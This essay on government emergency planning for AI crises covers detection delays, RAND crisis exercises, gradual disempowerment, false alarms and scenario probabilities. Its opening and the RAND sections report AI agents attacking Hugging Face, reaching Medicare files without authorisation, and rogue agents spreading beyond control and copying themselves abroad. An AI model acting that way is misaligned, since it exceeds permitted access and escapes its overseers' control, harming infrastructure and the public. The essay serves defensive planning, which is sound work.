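Recent incidents give some idea of how long it takes to learn what AI agents have done. AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July, nine days after the attack began. In another case, an OpenAI agent reached files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The Australian government learned of this on 10 September, 84 days later.

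These intervals show how long some plans would have been delayed. They are not warning times, because the dates do not show when serious harm would have begun, or whether there was any. In July, a plan that depended on OpenAI recognising its own agents could not have started until a week after the attack was over. The hospital plan's assumption that the developer will spot the intrusion within an hour and ring the ministry now looks optimistic.

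An 84-day delay would be too long in any sudden crisis but tolerable in the example of slow faults, where it would leave four weeks to spare. The two Medicare dates do not show how long it took to notice the access and how long it then took to report it. Planners would need both figures, because better monitoring shortens only the first and a legal deadline shortens only the second. Both incidents became public, and there may be slower ones that nobody has noticed yet.

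### RAND's Day After exercises

RAND has rehearsed AI emergencies with officials and researchers in a series called the Day After exercises. Each lasts two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to 16 people play the president's senior security advisers, who receive a briefing, argue about what to recommend, and then learn how the crisis has developed. The scenarios are set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

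*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a crisis game that begins with a cyber attack on vehicles, robots, water and power. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading through computer systems around the world.

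The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan, but if the agents were acting on their own, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. A government can hardly mobilise against a country while asking for its close cooperation, so players in every run wanted faster ways to trace an attack. In the scenario, they learned who was responsible after a week, about as long as OpenAI took after the July attack ended.

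Some measures made sense whoever was responsible for the attacks, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Because players were unsure whether more attacks would follow, they leaned towards more aggressive action, even if it caused disruption. They also doubted that the government could shut down selected machines, or that anyone had a list of which ones to unplug first. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once rogue agents had spread this far.

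*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, somebody accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, causing a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. In Two Moonshots, an exercise that Predd and colleagues ran six times, US intelligence agencies report that China is spending $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Later, an American company says it has reached AGI and asks for government support.

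| Scenario | Runs | What participants found they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | A way to check technical claims about AI, and a framework for working with AI companies |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Rapid analysis of AI systems and attacks, tougher infrastructure, and a response plan written beforehand |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | Above all, better monitoring of disease and earlier warning |

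In Two Moonshots, recommendations also depended on how much time participants thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. People looking at the same reports therefore disagreed about the warning time.

The results show what participants wanted, but not whether the measures would work. Of the 50 people in the Robot Insurgency runs, 33 were analysts and 17 were current or former officials. In one run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. Even so, it is striking that players in the middle of an emergency mostly asked for things that somebody would have had to build before it started.

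All three scenarios begin after somebody has decided that there is a crisis and called a meeting. Smith and colleagues chose this starting point because they expect American policy on AGI to develop mainly through specific incidents, and they designed the series to study sudden changes. The scenarios therefore don't test whether officials would connect a series of small signs, who would have the standing to call a meeting, or what officials would do if no single event seemed to justify one.

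At the end of some runs, players were asked what the government could have done beforehand. This brings in the gradual escalation, but the players already know how it ended. Like historians studying Pearl Harbor, they will find it easy to pick out the signals, an advantage the officials in Hawaii did not have.

A test of whether officials notice a slow-onset crisis would have to hide its start from them. Organisers could mix ordinary-looking reports into officials' normal work over three months and record the date on which somebody first asked for a meeting. Some runs should contain no crisis, so that organisers can also count false alarms. This would take far more effort than a two-hour game, and participants would have to agree in advance to being tested without knowing when. An easier version could keep the two-hour format but set the turns a year apart, with no event dramatic enough to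 make the news.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system breaking out or seizing power. They reason that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems do the work, leaders need fewer people and have less reason to care what people want.

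No one has to intend this result. A firm that keeps its human staff may lose business to one that doesn't, and a ministry with human caseworkers looks slow and expensive beside one that has automated. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder to resist losing it in another. Workers who are no longer needed can't strike, for example, so they have less influence over laws on how far automation can go. Kulveit and colleagues think people could eventually lose too much influence to reverse the process.

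Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that such a failure is plausible if developers can cheaply make each AI system do what its owner intends, because people could then ask their own systems whether they were losing influence and what to do about it. One reply is that good advice wouldn't remove competitive pressure. A hospital manager whose AI adviser warns against depending on AI may still have to cut staff to balance the budget.

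States that live on oil revenue, and so depend less on taxing their citizens, are a rough historical comparison. Many are undemocratic, as the theory would suggest. Norway is a clear exception, but it had democratic institutions before it had oil revenue. Strong institutions may therefore protect people if they exist before the money arrives, which is a reason to act early.

The argument also matters less if AI advances very quickly. If AI systems took over AI research in the next few years, societies would not have decades to drift, and a sudden crisis might come first. But two or three years of growing dependence could still make that crisis worse, because a hospital that cannot work without AI cannot easily switch off a dangerous system. The theory is also hard to test, since almost any use of AI in place of people looks like an early stage of the drift.

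An emergency planner can leave open whether humanity as a whole would lose control, because a hospital that can no longer treat patients without AI has a serious problem either way. The theory is mainly useful in a scenario set for supplying a case in which every decision is reasonable and nobody breaks a rule, but the government still ends up unable to do something essential.

### What each onset requires

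A government has to decide in advance who can act without asking for approval in a sudden crisis. It should state what this person may do, on what evidence, and for how long. For example, a duty official might have the power to disconnect a named type of system for up to 24 hours if two independent sources report that it is spreading. Ministers would then have to renew the order or let it lapse.

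The safest powers to delegate are those that make sense whoever caused the incident and that officials can undo. Isolating a data centre meets both conditions fairly well. Retaliating against a foreign state can't be undone and makes sense only if that state is responsible. The Robot Insurgency players found that their options for responding to China were incompatible with those for responding to rogue agents. Ministers should keep the decision to retaliate, even though it will take longer.

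Authority to act faster does little for gradual escalation, because nobody feels the need to use it. Signposts help because officials decide what will count as a reason to act before anyone is under pressure to explain the evidence away. One signpost might be unexplained faults in three hospitals within a month. If officials choose the threshold only after the faults appear, the arguments for waiting that Betts describes will apply at every stage.

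Some slow changes have no good signpost, and fixed review dates are more useful for these. Officials meet every three months whether or not anything has happened, and someone has to explain what has changed both since the last meeting and since the start. In the example of slow faults, meeting this often leaves enough time for a decision and a repair.

A limit on accumulated change can trigger a review even when each step is too small to trigger one by itself. Suppose that all 50 wards of a hospital group can run for a day without AI in 2026, and that three wards lose this ability each year. A rule requiring a review when more than five wards lose the ability in one year would never trigger one, even though only 20 wards would still have it after ten years. A rule requiring a review once ten wards have lost the ability since 2026 would trigger one in the fourth year.

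The comparison has to use a fixed starting point, or each year's loss becomes the new normal. Managers could still raise the limit whenever they reached it. The hospital group can make that harder by requiring a published reason and the consent of someone outside management.

A crisis that builds slowly and then turns sudden requires both kinds of preparation. The hospital needs a limit on how much it hands over to AI and a plan for the day the system fails. Switching the system off for a few hours every year, on a quiet day with extra staff present, helps with both. Staff practice for the emergency, and the hospital can see whether they are losing the ability to cope.

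### False alarms

Faster detection and delegated authority both make it more likely that officials will act on a mistake. Suppose a serious AI incident happens on one day in a thousand, and a monitoring system catches 95 per cent of incidents but raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of quiet days. Over a thousand days, officials can expect about 20 false alarms and at most one real alarm, so fewer than one alarm in 20 would be real.

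With these figures, officials should act on such an alarm only if the response would prevent at least 22 times as much harm in a real incident as it causes each time they use it. Phoning the developer easily meets that condition. Disconnecting a data centre that serves thousands of customers may not, and after five or six unnecessary disconnections the customers would probably persuade a minister to withdraw the officials' authority to do it.

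Officials can make their response less disruptive by acting in stages. At the first alarm, they might only preserve records and call the developer. If a second, independent source confirmed the alarm, they could isolate the affected machines. Ministers would decide on any wider shutdown. But each stage takes time. In the break-in scenario where a duty official decides, there are only 45 minutes to spare, so the plan would fail if confirmation took an hour.

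Independent confirmation has prevented serious mistakes. On 9 November 1979, American warning screens showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing, and called off the alert within minutes. The check worked because the sensors did not depend on the faulty computer. Two AI monitors built on the same model might make the same error and confirm each other's false alarm.

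False alarms matter less in slow crises, because the usual response is a meeting or an audit. A ministry could accept a threshold at which three out of four meetings proved unnecessary, as long as the meetings were short and somebody recorded why each one ended without action. The record is useful because a harmless explanation for one fault may be convincing alone, but less so once officials see that the same hospitals had four faults in a year, each explained away.

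## Whether scenarios should carry probabilities, and how detailed they should be

Officials who know that a serious incident happens on one day in a thousand can work out which alarms justify a drastic response. Nobody knows that figure for frontier AI. Planners disagree about whether to estimate it anyway, and whether to give each scenario a probability. British officials give probabilities for the scenarios in the national risk register, while the Government Office for Science treats likelihood as outside the scope of its AI 2030 scenarios.

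### Dividing a budget

Probabilities matter most when money is short. The ministry compared a response team, a monitoring programme and a mixed plan with smaller versions of both. It chose the mixed plan because its maximum regret was the lowest, but that calculation gave a quiet future no more weight than a disaster. The table also shows the average loss from each plan under two invented sets of probabilities.

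| Plan | Maximum regret | Average loss if each crisis has a 5% chance | Average loss if sudden has 20% and slow has 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response team | 50 | 13.5 | 36 |
| Monitoring and audit | 60 | 18.5 | 30 |
| Smaller version of both | 15 | 21.5 | 29 |

The mixed plan has the highest average loss of the three if both crises are unlikely, and the lowest if they are fairly likely. A ministry that buys it without discussing probabilities is either assuming that a crisis is quite likely or paying a lot to avoid a large mistake, and it would be better off knowing which.

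Planners also use judgements of likelihood to exclude absurd scenarios. A plausible scenario needs a chain of causes, but an inventive writer can supply one for almost anything. For example, a rogue AI system could bribe the hospital's night manager, cleaners and generator engineer in the same week. Planners who refuse to rehearse this scenario are judging it unlikely, even if they don't record that judgement. Recording it makes it easier for a colleague to challenge.

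### How numbers can mislead

Opponents of probabilities reply that officials forget where a number came from, as happened with the British estimate of 200 deaths from a new infectious disease.

Probabilities also make it easy to drop unlikely scenarios one at a time. Suppose a government has 30 scenarios, each with a 1 per cent chance of happening this year, and excludes each one as too unlikely. If the scenarios are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 26 per cent. The likelihood floor in the British register created the same danger at much lower probabilities.

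Two identical probabilities can rest on very different evidence. A hospital might put the chance of a generator failure at 1 per cent after thousands of tests, and the chance of a runaway AI system at 1 per cent because five people guessed. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) explains that risk analysts increasingly want each probability to come with a judgement of how strong the knowledge behind it is. Some analysts also reserve part of the total probability for outcomes nobody has thought of. This is more honest than treating the list as complete, but it doesn't tell the hospital what to prepare for.

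The way people are asked for a probability can greatly change their answer. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, cites a 2023 survey by the same institute about human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5 per cent when people gave a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times smaller, when they gave odds and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

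A researcher who worked on the institute's later survey replied that this difficulty is particular to measuring very low probabilities, and that wording does not typically affect surveys this way. That is a fair defence of surveys in general, but it is less reassuring to emergency planners, because many of the events they plan for have very low probabilities.

### What a percentage beside a scenario means

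Even a carefully chosen percentage can be ambiguous. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute gave its expert panel three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any human software engineer. The institute reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23 per cent chance and slow progress 28 per cent.

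The institute had not asked for those chances, however. It had asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. A blogger who writes as titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, separates three questions that are easy to confuse:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is it that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
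- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23 per cent chance. She expects the panel to announce it 90 per cent of the time if it happens and 20 per cent of the time if it doesn't. Her answer to the second question should be 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36 per cent.

The third question asks for the number of members who will choose "rapid", not for a probability. If the expert expects 90 members out of 100 to choose "rapid" in one case and 20 in the other, her best answer depends on how the institute scores it. Under the institute's squared-error rule, she should give the average weighted by how likely she thinks each case is, about 36. If the institute had scored absolute error instead, she should have said 20. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey, and one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread the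 question.

Bouchard also objected that the panel had no option for progress slower than "slow". That scenario included household robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes, and AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. Setting the lowest option this high might have led the panel to predict faster progress. A researcher on the survey replied that "slow" would still be the "best match" for anything slower, and that some panel members thought the slow scenario had already happened. The survey used only one version of the question, so we can't tell how much the wording mattered.

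The institute defended its main choice by arguing that it can score a forecast of how the panel will vote in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". It also pointed out that this was one of 18 questions and that its findings rested on several kinds of evidence. But it corrected the wording of its report and the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, which now give the 23 per cent as a share of the panel. titotal suggests asking for the probability directly and adding another question that the institute can score.

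The same ambiguity would affect a ministry that put percentages beside its own scenarios. If the percentages mean "closest match", they add up to 100 even when no scenario resembles what happens. They also depend on which other scenarios are in the set. Suppose officials give a sudden hospital crisis 60 per cent and a slow one 40. If they then split the sudden crisis into two versions with 30 per cent each, the slow crisis becomes the most likely scenario on the list, even though the officials' views have not changed.

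### Plausible, consequential and demanding

Sarma and colleagues propose a middle course from defence planning. American planners prepare for a war over Taiwan while still arguing about how likely it is. They choose scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding, especially those nobody has adequately prepared for.

A hospital losing its network for ten minutes is plausible but would have few consequences. If the developer notices the break-in and switches the system off within an hour, patients could still come to harm, but the government would have to do little more than make phone calls. A scenario in which the developer denies owning the system and copies are spreading abroad meets all three criteria.

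In this approach, planners use forecasts to write scenarios rather than to choose between them. For example, they can use a forecast of the length of task that AI will be able to complete in 2028 to work out what an intruding system could do that year. Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how much a chip restriction or an investment would change when a capability arrives. They think officials have made little use of forecasts partly because most don't answer such questions.

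Forecasts can also supply signposts. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise their slower scenarios once AI systems can complete weeks-long software projects on their own, or once AI automates more than half of AI research. They also suggest that officials should base safety measures on what AI systems can do, but can adjust help for workers as job losses appear.

The three criteria don't fully solve the original problem. People who call a scenario implausible may still mean it is unlikely. Planners also can't tell from the criteria how much to spend on each scenario. And Sarma and colleagues expect plans for demanding scenarios to work well in easier ones, but the British influenza plans did not work well for COVID-19.

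Planners can fill part of the gap by using probabilities after they have chosen the scenarios. They can ask how likely each scenario would have to be to change the decision, rather than how likely it is. With the losses in the table, the response team has a lower average loss than monitoring unless the slow crisis is at least 9 percentage points more likely than the sudden one. Officials who could never agree on two exact probabilities may be able to agree on whether the difference is that large, and if they can't, they at least know where they disagree.

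### Why detail makes a story less likely and more convincing

A scenario for an exercise needs names, times and places, but each added detail makes the exact story less likely. Suppose a story about the hospital has ten independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of happening. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. If some steps make others more likely, the figure is higher, but the story cannot be more likely than its least likely step.

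People often judge a more detailed description to be more likely. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option cannot be more likely, but 85 per cent of the students chose it.

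Professional forecasters made the same kind of error. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both that break and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14 per cent for the break alone and 0.47 per cent for both events. Adding the invasion as a cause made the break seem more than three times as likely, although relations could also break off without an invasion.

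Each forecaster in that experiment saw only one version, so none of them could notice the contradiction. Officials reading a single vivid scenario are in the same position. Tversky and Kahneman also found that people make the error much less often when they estimate how many cases out of 100 fit each description. A planner could therefore ask, "In how many of 100 break-ins would the developer deny owning the system?"

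A detailed scenario is unlikely to happen exactly as written, which is a serious problem if it is used as a forecast but a smaller one if it is used to test a plan. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and a hospital's plan fails at only one of them, when an AI system copies itself abroad. Thousands of other scenarios include that step, so a government that prepares for it is partly prepared for all of them. Planners should therefore weigh the probability of the kind of event that needs a given response, and ignore the probability of the exact scenario.

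### What scenario exercises did to experts' forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested whether imagining several futures makes experts better forecasters, and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). His participants included specialists on Canada, where Quebec might have seceded, and specialists on Japan. They estimated the probabilities of a few broad outcomes, worked through scenarios that divided those outcomes into more specific ones, and then estimated again.

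The exercise made many of them less consistent. Each specific future seemed more likely once they had imagined how it might come about, so their probabilities added up to well over 100 per cent. For example, somebody might begin by giving the status quo 60 per cent and change 40. After reading four stories about different kinds of change, the same person might give each of them 20 per cent without lowering the 60, for a total of 140. (These figures are invented.)

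The effect was strongest among the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and had been the better forecasters. Hedgehogs, who explain most events with one big idea, tended to dismiss scenarios that didn't fit it. The exercise therefore did least for the people whose overconfidence it was meant to reduce, and it made some good forecasters worse.

These results are a strong reason not to take probabilities from people who have just spent a day writing scenarios. A ministry could collect its estimates beforehand, or from people outside the exercise, and check that they add up. The results are much weaker evidence against using scenarios to test plans, because an official who overestimates the chance that a developer will lie may still be right to ask what the government would do if that happened.

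### Probable, plausible and surprising

Planners who reject probabilities usually tell people to imagine "plausible" futures instead, expecting the word to broaden their thinking. Derbyshire and colleagues tested this with 264 university graduates recruited online. Participants studied diagrams of what might drive COVID-19 deaths in England and house prices in the United Kingdom. They saw the latest figures, from August 2021, and then gave a high and a low value for a month in 2022. One group gave "probable" values, another "plausible" values and another "surprising" values.

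| Word in the question | Average gap between high and low house price | Average gap between high and low monthly deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | About £76,000 | About 5,100 |
| Plausible | About £91,000 | About 7,400 |
| Surprising | About £193,000 | About 25,000 |

Each figure is the midpoint between the average for people who saw simple diagrams and the average for people who saw complex ones. The complexity of the diagrams had no significant effect on the ranges.

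Researchers often describe such gaps by their effect size, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. For house prices, "surprising" differed from "plausible" by 0.66 and from "probable" by 0.85, while "plausible" differed from "probable" by 0.27. For deaths, the figures were 0.29, 0.33 and 0.19, in the same order.

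The averages for deaths are unreliable, because a few people gave enormous numbers. The researchers also used one-sided tests, which make it easier to find a difference in the expected direction. Under two-sided tests, the gap between "plausible" and "probable" would not be statistically significant for either subject, and the gap between "surprising" and "plausible" would be significant only for house prices. The house price result is therefore more reliable than the result for deaths.

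Derbyshire and colleagues conclude that people treat "plausible" much like "probable", because they judge both by what has happened before. Their follow-up questionnaire only partly supports this. Participants who had worked with "surprising" values grouped the statements about probability and plausibility together, but the other two groups mostly separated them.

The experiment also leaves out most of a real exercise. Participants worked alone for about 20 minutes on one step of a process that usually takes a group several days, and they were not experts on disease or housing. The researchers measured the width of the ranges, but a wider range can be a worse guess.

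Even so, a planner could use the result with little extra work. Suppose officials ask how many hospitals could plausibly lose their networks on the same day, and the answer is three. If they ask for a surprising number instead, somebody may say 40. They can then look for a cause, and might find that 40 hospitals buy their patient record system from the same company. If a serious search turns up no cause, they can drop the scenario. Plausibility is more useful for testing ideas people already have than for prompting new ones.

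Planners should ask for surprises in both directions. When people gave values for deaths, the word "surprising" raised their high values but made no significant difference to their low ones, partly because deaths cannot fall below zero. Planners who don't specify both directions may get only disasters and miss the future in which a danger fades and an expensive programme is no longer needed.

### The case for one detailed story

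*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to describe the future of AI in a single detailed storyline. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI systems that speed up its own research. China steals one of them, and a Chinese rival follows closely. By the end of 2027, AI surpasses people at every task. The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which the company slows down.

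The authors wrote the story one period at a time, so that each stage had to follow from the last, then discarded it and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Unlike most scenario planners, they aimed to predict accurately. When the interviewer Jasmine Sun raised the complaint that the work was "just sci-fi", Kokotajlo replied that most fiction aims to entertain or prove a point, whereas he was trying to work out what would happen.

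They included so much detail partly so that other people could check it. For example, they predicted that AI agents would score 65 per cent on a test of basic computer tasks by the middle of 2025, compared with 38 per cent for an existing system. In a shorter scenario written in 2021, Kokotajlo correctly predicted American controls on chip exports and training runs costing 100 million dollars. Readers can judge an author by such predictions, which is hard to do when a scenario's only claim is that AI "advances rapidly".

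Detail can also expose weak policies. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, describes writing a later story in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development. The writers realised that neither country would trust the other without a way to check compliance, and that much of the technology for this did not exist, so they went back and added, earlier in the story, an urgent programme to develop it. A policy paper could have recommended "a verified pause" without anyone noticing that the technology was missing.

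The hospital's plan could benefit in the same way. Writing out the scene behind "The government will seek help from another state" could reveal practical obstacles. For example, it might be three in the morning in one country and a public holiday in the other, and the official on duty might not know which of the other country's ministries is responsible for data centres.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a story doesn't show which parts its authors are sure of, and that readers may argue over details that don't matter. Writers can gain confidence without having understood the difficult parts. They may also come to think their own story more likely because they can picture it clearly, much as Tetlock's experts did. The group regards fixating on one story as perhaps the biggest risk, and wants policies that would also work in many other futures.

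Some details in *AI 2027* are there only because a story needs them. Kokotajlo et al. say in a footnote that they were not at all confident in their account of how the American government pays OpenBrain, but wanted something concrete. A reader who skips the footnotes can't distinguish this guess from a forecast based on years of data.

The title caused a similar misunderstanding. When the story was published, its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but they thought AGI would more likely than not come later. For example, if 2027 has an 18 per cent chance, 2028 has 15, 2029 has 12 and 2030 has 8, then 2027 is the most likely year, but the total doesn't pass 50 per cent until 2030. Enough readers missed this distinction that the authors added a note in November 2025. They had also said from the start that the progress described for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five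 times faster or slower, taking as little as ten weeks or as long as five years.

Other critics reject the story's assumptions. Sarma and colleagues call it the most detailed public statement of the view that more computing power and AI-assisted research are enough to reach AGI. The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks human-level intelligence requires an understanding of the physical world that language models lack, so he would reject the story from an early chapter onward. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post questioned its advice to assume that governments follow their incentives, since some leaders act on pride or whim.

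The authors later judged that AI progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in the story, and afterwards put the figure nearer 75 per cent. At a constant 65 per cent, events set in December 2027 would happen around May 2029, and at 75 per cent around November 2028. The true delay could be quite different, because progress in the story accelerates once AI does most of the research. But a scenario that is 11 to 17 months early can still be useful. A law that allows officials to disconnect a data centre still applies if the emergency comes late, though an exercise built around the AI systems of 2027 might need rewriting.

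Kokotajlo told the Lawfare podcast that with unlimited time the authors would have described a range of futures. A government also has limited time, but it can choose which parts of a scenario to detail. The hospital scenario needs a precise account of who learns what, when, and whom they can reach, because the plan depends on it, but not the name of the developer's chief executive or the state of the stock market. Planners can test whether a detail matters by changing it. If the plan still works, they can leave the detail out or vary it between exercises so that nobody mistakes it for a prediction.

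### Whether scenario sets improve decisions

Experiments published in 1993 and 1996 showed that scenarios change what people think. Researchers asked participants, before and after a scenario exercise, for a range that they were 90 per cent sure would contain some future value. The width of the range indicated how uncertain participants felt, but not whether they would make a better decision.

Other studies look more directly at decisions. Meissner and Wulf (2013) found in an experiment that a full scenario exercise made people's choices depend less on how the options were worded. In field experiments by Phadnis and colleagues (2015), experts judged long-term investments before and after considering scenarios. They rated an investment higher or lower depending on how well it did in the scenarios they saw, and they leaned towards more flexible options. This suggests that scenarios can influence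 real choices, which increases both the value of a well-chosen set and the danger of a badly chosen one.

*The Scenario Quality Assessment Method* (Curnin, Brooks and Brooks, 2025) offers criteria for judging scenarios in crisis management and checks how far scholars and practitioners agree when applying them. Such agreement would help a ministry reject a careless scenario, but it is not evidence that high scores lead to better plans.

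Nobody appears to have shown that governments with a varied scenario set handle real crises better than governments without one. Shell's record and RAND's exercises don't settle the question. Derbyshire and colleagues say that a shortage of experiments has held the field back, and that experiments are scarce partly because a realistic one would need several hundred knowledgeable people working in comparable teams for days. Real crises are also too rare and too different from one another for a simple comparison of countries.

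In a smaller test, organisers could give some teams of officials a single worst case and others a varied set, and have each team write a plan with the same budget. All the teams would then face the same unfamiliar crisis, written by people who had seen none of the plans. If independent judges found that the teams with the varied set had more of what they needed, this would be better evidence for using varied sets than exists now. A third group could spend the same time on ordinary planning without scenarios, to check whether any improvement came just from thinking about the problem for several days.
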